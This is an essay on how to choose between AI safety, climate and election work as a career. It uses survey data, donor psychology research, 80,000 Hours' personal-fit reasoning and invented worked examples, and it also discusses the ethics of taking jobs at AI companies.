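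In a 2019 survey by Rethink Charity, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now favoured a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined the effective altruism movement. Of those who described their old cause, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. Just over half of the switchers chose the long-term future when they had to name a single broad cause.

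These surveys can't show whether learning more about the arguments turns people towards AI. People who already worry about AI have more reason to join a movement that funds AI safety, and people who care most about the climate have more reason to leave it and stop answering its surveys. In the 2019 data, people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future than otherwise similar people, but they may have asked for coaching because they already leaned that way. Rethink Charity also tried to predict people's choices from facts such as their gender, politics, diet and membership of online groups, but its models explained only 2 to 15% of the variation.

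### What the public worries about

Early in 2025, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults. Half rated the importance of ten causes, and the other half rated how far they supported donors giving to each one. Cancer research and mental health ranked highest on both questions. Climate change ranked low for importance because Republicans rated it much lower than Democrats did. Nuclear weapons ranked in the top four for importance but last as a cause for donors. This may be because people think disarmament is a job for governments, but it means that a poll about which problems matter is a poor guide to what people would support with their own money.

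Chapman University in California asks Americans each year what they are afraid of. In April 2026, 61.1% of its 1,221 respondents were afraid of corrupt government officials, the top fear for years. AI harming politics came third with 51.9%, and AI hurting the economy came seventh with 49.7%, according to the Japanese website カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026). Climate change ranked lower but within the top 25, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). The two fears closest to democratic erosion therefore came first and third, although corruption, such as a mayor taking bribes, is a different problem from a president ignoring the courts.

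Rankings of public fears can easily mislead. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, emphasises that people fear AI more than a loved one becoming seriously ill, but the difference was 0.1 percentage points, or about one respondent. Levels of fear also change for reasons that have little to do with danger. The share of people who feared corrupt officials fell from 69.1% in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) to 61.1% in the following year's results, which is not good evidence that officials had become more honest.

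Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. It is easy to tell a pollster that you are concerned, and the answers don't show how many of these people would put AI ahead of the climate or their own medical bills.

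### Why some causes attract people more than others

Political identity affects which dangers people take seriously, and AI is beginning to divide Americans as climate change already does. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share has since risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives.

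Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested one way this can happen in *Solution Aversion* (2014). In an experiment with 120 people, they gave Republicans and Democrats the same forecast of global warming, paired with different remedies. When the remedy was government regulation, 22% of the Republicans accepted the forecast. When it was a free-market policy, 55% did. The experiment was small, but it suggests a check for anyone choosing a cause. A person who dismisses AI risk, for example, might ask whether she would still dismiss it if the remedy were something she already wanted.

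People are also surprisingly insensitive to the size of a problem. In 1992, William Desvousges and colleagues asked more than 1,000 people how much they would pay to stop birds from drowning in oil ponds. Those who read that 2,000 birds died each year offered $80 on average, those who read 20,000 offered $78, and those who read 200,000 offered $88. A larger problem can even make people value help less. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997) that students valued a programme that saved 4,500 refugees more highly if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* proposes that this happens because any gift looks less effective as the number of people in danger grows, so donors feel less regret about keeping their money. The same feeling would draw someone choosing between a local election and the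 future of humanity towards the election, whether or not she could do more good there.

The best-known finding about emotion, that people give more after reading about one victim than after reading statistics about many, has not held up as well. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, in *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), paid people $5 for filling in a survey and invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about one hungry girl gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions gave $1.14. But Maximilian Maier and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the work with 1,004 people in 2023. *The elusive power of the individual victim*, which compared appeals about one victim with appeals about many, also found no such effect. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes experiments in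 which a child's picture made people feel more but did not make them willing to give more. It is therefore probably a mistake to assume that AI risk would attract more donors if appeals featured an identifiable victim.

Closeness to the recipients has a more reliable effect on giving. In the experiment reported in *Exposure to COVID-19 is associated with increased altruism*, people could divide money between local, national and global charities, and they gave the largest share to local ones. *Factors impacting effective altruism*, which repeated earlier experiments with about 1,400 Americans, also found that people favoured their own group. They preferred charities that seemed to waste little and liked to split a gift among several. A preference for people nearby can be a considered moral view, but someone who thinks distance is irrelevant has reason to watch for it in her own choices.

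Good information isn't always enough to make people choose the most effective cause. In *Impediments to Effective Altruism* (2018), Jonathan Berman and colleagues gave people easily comparable figures on what different charities achieved, and many still chose a less effective charity because they liked its cause. Participants relied on the figures much more when they imagined choosing an investment or distributing aid on behalf of an organisation. A person torn between causes could therefore ask which one she would recommend if it were her job to advise a stranger.

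*It's not you (well, it is a bit you), it's me* sorted 960 comments on why people had or had not given to a charity of their choice. Of these, 192 mentioned whether charities were effective and 62 mentioned a personal connection. In *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*, liking a cause affected which information people looked up but not how they divided their money. All of this research concerns small gifts. People choosing their life's work may think harder about the decision, or they may have more reason to rationalise it.

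### From a cause to a job

A shortlist of two or three causes is enough to start with. If AI comes first on one reasonable set of assumptions and climate change on another, both belong on the list. Finding out which jobs are available may then help more with the choice than spending more weeks arguing over probabilities.

The next step is to name those jobs, since working on a cause means doing a specific job. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce AI risk* lists paths including technical research, security, computer hardware, policy, advocacy and grantmaking. A mediocre job in AI policy could easily do less good than an excellent one in climate policy, even if AI jobs do more good on average.

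Then comes personal fit, meaning how well a particular person would do a job compared with others who might take it. 80,000 Hours' *Advanced series* treats fit as a multiplier:

good done in a job = average good done in that job × personal fit

Someone with a fit of 2 does twice as much as the average person in the same job, and someone with a fit of 0.5 does half as much.

Fit varies more in some kinds of work than in others. According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), the top tenth of people in many ordinary jobs produce about a quarter of the output, which gives them a fit of 2.5. The differences are larger in research and other complex work. One study of leaders in several fields credited the top tenth with about half of all contributions and the bottom half with 15%. The average person in the top tenth therefore had a fit of 5 and the average person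 in the bottom half had a fit of 0.3, a 17-fold difference.

Some of that difference is luck or fame. A reader commenting on *How much does performance differ between people* doubts that a novelist who stays on the bestseller list 25 times as long as the median author on it is 25 times as talented. The novelist may be slightly better and have a better publicist, and researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite. 80,000 Hours accepts that people's past results differ by more than anyone can predict, but points out that scientists' early results predict their later ones, even after allowing for luck.

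Prediction is the harder problem. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* reproduces a review of hiring methods in which the best, an interview with set questions and scores, had a correlation of only 0.42 with later performance. If both measures follow a bell curve, then

expected performance = 0.42 × interview score

with each measured in standard deviations from the average. A candidate whose score is two standard deviations above average, in about the top 2%, should expect to perform at 0.84 above, or around the top 20%. Unstructured interviews, the method closest to trusting your gut, had a correlation of 0.19, and tests that match people's interests to jobs had 0.24.

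A tenfold difference in fit is rare between two jobs that a person could already do, but much more likely if she is established in one field and might not get hired in the other. Suppose she has a 20% chance of getting into AI safety research and would then do half as well as the average researcher. Her expected fit there is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, a tenth of her fit in her present field if she is average in it.

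Because guesses about fit are so unreliable, they are worth testing, starting with the tests that take the least time. 80,000 Hours suggests two to five hours of reading, then a conversation with someone in the field and another with a friend who can give an outside view, followed by three more conversations and a book or two. All of this takes less than a working week. The next test is a project of one to four weeks, and only then an internship or degree. Applying for several jobs also tests fit, since employers have seen many people succeed and fail. It makes sense to stop when the answers no longer change the ranking or the time set aside runs out.

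Whichever cause someone picks, they should set a date to review the choice, perhaps six months to two years ahead. It helps to write down beforehand what would change their mind, such as 30 applications without an interview. They can also imagine that the plan has already failed and explain why. People working on AI may want the shorter interval, since forecasters sharply changed the dates by which they expect advanced AI within three months in 2026.

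### Three people, three answers

In the comparison of where extra money would do the most good, AI had a 26-fold lead over climate change on one set of guesses and little or no lead on others. A fivefold lead is a reasonable figure to try because it is roughly the geometric midpoint between a tie and 26. In the table, one unit is the good that an average person working on the climate or elections does in a year, and an average AI safety researcher does five units a year. All the numbers are invented.

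| Person | Job | Average good per year | Fit | Good this person would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate engineer | Connecting wind farms to the grid | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| | AI safety research | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| | Protecting the grid from attacks that use AI | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Machine learning graduate | Forecasting wind and weather | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| | AI safety research | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Election lawyer | Election cases in an ordinary year | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
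| | General AI policy | 5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| | Legal limits on AI-enabled power grabs | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |

The engineer is 45 and has 20 years of work ahead of her. Work on AI is five times as valuable as work in her present cause, but she is ten times as good a fit for her present job as for AI research, so she would do twice as much good by staying. AI research would be the better choice only if the gap between the causes were more than tenfold. In the hiring review, years of experience had a correlation of just 0.07 with performance, but those studies compared applicants for the same kind of job, most of whom had some relevant background. They don't suggest that a wind engineer could perform as well as her colleagues on a machine learning team.

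Her fit of 0.2 is an average over two possibilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that she would make an average AI researcher, with a fit of 1, and a 90% chance that she would be hopeless, with a fit of 0.1. If she retrains for two years without finding out first, she should expect to do about 17 units of good in the remaining 18 years, compared with 40 if she stays. Now suppose a one-month project would tell her which is true. In the lucky case she would do 18 × 5 = 90 units instead of 40, so the project is worth

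0.1 × (90 − 40) = 5 units

and it costs her a month of her present work, or about 0.17 units. A real project would be much less reliable than that, but it would be worth doing even if it had only a tenth of this value.

She might do better still without leaving her field. Electricity grids will need protection from attackers who use AI, and she already knows how grids fail. Moving to grid security would multiply the average value of the work by 2.5 and halve her fit, for a total of 2.5 units against 2 in her current work. That lead is too small to trust, but if she could do the new work as well as the old, the totals would be 5 and 2. AI work within a person's current field is the best choice when the gain in importance outweighs the loss of fit, and often that loss is small. Andy Revkin, a journalist who has covered the climate for decades, has partly made this kind of move. In *A Blunt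 Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he explains that he spends more and more of his time on AI because he thinks it matters alongside the climate and humane government.

The choice of cause matters more for the graduate, who is 24, because he has no expertise to give up and his training is useful in both fields. He would be better at forecasting the wind, but AI safety still comes out more than three times as good.

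Many other people want the AI safety job, so he may add less by taking it than the full value of his work. If the runner-up would have done 80% as well, hiring him instead adds only 1 unit to that post, plus whatever the runner-up goes on to do elsewhere. The forecasting job might have few applicants, the best of whom would do half as well as he would, so he would add 0.75 units there. The AI job would then add only a third more than the forecasting job, instead of more than three times as much. It would regain its larger lead if the AI safety group has been unable to fill the post. He can ask the group about this, and the answer could matter more to his choice than another month of reading about extinction.

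He also has to decide whether to spend five years on a doctorate. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will take over the research he is training for before he finishes, the expected value of the career that follows is halved. He would also find out sooner whether he is good at the work if he took a job or a short fellowship now.

The lawyer's best choice depends on whether a close national election is near. In an ordinary year, she would do about as much good in general AI policy as in court. She would do much more by drafting limits on AI-enabled power grabs, because she knows how emergency powers work and how officials get around legal limits. But if there were a close national election next year, her usual work would be worth three times as much, or 7.5 units, and she should stay in it until the election is over, then move to work on power grabs. Hardly anyone works on them yet,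 so she may have to persuade a law school or a foundation to create the position.

The table also includes an unstated moral choice that affects her more than the other two. It gives election work the same average value as climate work, but if she thinks living under a government people can remove is worth far more than that, she might value election work at 3 units. Her work would then be worth 7.5 units even in an ordinary year, and staying would be right.

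These results depend on a fivefold gap between causes. 80,000 Hours thinks that choosing a different problem might increase a person's impact by more than 100 times. With a hundredfold gap, even the engineer's fit of 0.2 would give AI research 20 units against 2. Yet 80,000 Hours also advises people never to take a high-impact job they would be bad at. That advice is consistent with a hundredfold gap if a very poor fit means doing no good at all, or taking up the time of better colleagues. But a reader who believes in a gap that large should worry less about moderate differences in fit than the advice implies.

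### Borrowed opinions and crowded job markets

Most people can't check every estimate themselves, so they rely on someone else's ranking. Relying on a single source for everything is risky. In the 2024 survey, effective altruists who gave AI high priority were more likely to disagree that the movement should defer to mainstream experts. That may reflect independent thinking, but a person can distrust outside experts and still accept whatever her friends believe. If thousands of graduates follow 80,000 Hours' published list, any mistake in it will affect thousands of careers.

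Career advice changes over time. When 80,000 Hours relaunched its career guide, it substantially changed its recommendations about building skills and connections, and put more emphasis on avoiding harm. The new emphasis on harm followed the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had gone into finance to give his earnings away. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. Someone who had planned her career around the old guide would have been wise to read the new one, and to ask a climate scientist or an election official what it leaves out.

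Popular advice also sends many people after the same few jobs. In 2019, an anonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum described applying for about 20 jobs at effective altruist organisations without getting one. A contractor who was about to join the staff of the charity 80,000 Hours conceded in *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* that the charity's material might have accidentally contributed to such problems. The contractor thought most people's best options were outside effective altruist organisations, in jobs that 80,000 Hours and its readers were less likely to notice.

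The odds can be worse than they feel. If 100 similar people apply for each post, a candidate who tries for 20 of them has a chance of

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%, and less if the employers all look for the same things. A backup plan is therefore part of the choice. Training in security or public law will still be useful to someone who never gets an AI safety job, whereas two years spent on a narrow research topic may not be.

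### Burning out

A researcher who does 5 units of good a year but burns out after three years does 15 units in total. She would do 40 in a job where she did 2 units a year for 20 years. Partly for this reason, 80,000 Hours almost never encourages people to pursue a career they dislike.

But the sums change for someone who is sure that all the important decisions about AI will be made within the next three years. The sprint still gives 15 units, but the steady job now gives only 6. This argument is plausible enough to put people who work on AI at particular risk of exhaustion. But it requires more confidence about dates than anyone has, and if the decisive years turn out to be 2032 to 2035, people who burned out in 2029 won't be there to help. Working at a pace they could keep up for ten years would produce less in the short scenario, but they could still contribute in the long one.

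### Jobs at AI companies

Working on safety inside an AI company may reduce the risk, but it may also help the company build dangerous systems sooner. If a year of the graduate's research prevented 5 units of harm and caused 4, the net benefit would be 1 unit, which is less than he would achieve by forecasting the wind.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In a statement that Revkin reprinted, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly." He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but felt they had to take part because nobody else would act responsibly.

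Philosophers have argued about that reasoning for decades. In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George who needs work and is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, a keener rival will take the job and advance the research faster. By a simple calculation of consequences, George should accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest convictions as just one more item to weigh against everyone else's preferences.

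80,000 Hours generally recommends against jobs that do substantial harm, even if the benefits seem larger. But careful people do have reasons to work inside AI companies. Some safety work, such as searching a model's inner workings for a hidden goal, needs access that outsiders seldom get. The company's decisions may also depend on who helps make them.

The defence that somebody else would do the job anyway is weaker than it sounds, because it discounts the good a person does as well as the harm. A replacement who would train the next model just as fast might also run the safety tests just as well. A candidate can ask what the team has stopped or delayed, whether its members may publish bad news, and whether her work would speed up the next model. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge and ability. Such a job is much harder to defend as safety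 work than one testing finished models for deception. A candidate also benefits from deciding before her first pay cheque what would make her resign, since shares in the company will make leaving more expensive.

### Objections to planning a career this way

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan argued in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015) that effective altruism focuses on what one individual should do and leaves the institutions that cause so much suffering as they are. The formula for a job's value has this weakness because it holds everyone else's behaviour fixed. One more member of a protest movement therefore seems to add almost nothing, although a large enough movement can change a law or bring down a government. 80,000 Hours can reply that its list of careers includes electoral politics and advocacy, which answers the charge of ignoring politics but doesn't fix the formula. Someone thinking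 of joining a campaign has to estimate what the whole campaign might win and how much she would add to its chances.

A related problem arises if everyone makes the same comparison separately. Suppose AI safety needs 50 lawyers, but 500 well-informed ones decide to move there, leaving nobody to argue election cases. Each may have reasoned well from last year's figures. 80,000 Hours recommends that people who coordinate closely consider comparative advantage, so that a lawyer who is slightly worse than her colleague at AI policy but far better in court stays in court. This works when people talk to each other, but among strangers the best substitute is to check how many people have recently moved into the field.

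Others object that such advice suits graduates with several good offers and little debt. A nurse with two children can't spend two years retraining for a 10% chance of success. Advisers reply that people can do good in almost any job by giving money or taking part in politics. That may well be the right answer for the nurse, and it makes choosing a cause much easier, because she can support election monitors this year and AI safety the next without giving up her job.

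Finally, nobody has shown that people who follow this procedure do more good than people who trust their instincts. A career charity with more applicants than it can coach could offer places by lottery, then compare the applicants who were offered places with those who weren't ten years later. The charity would still have to decide how to measure the good each group had done, but it could at least learn whether coaching leads people into jobs they keep and do well.
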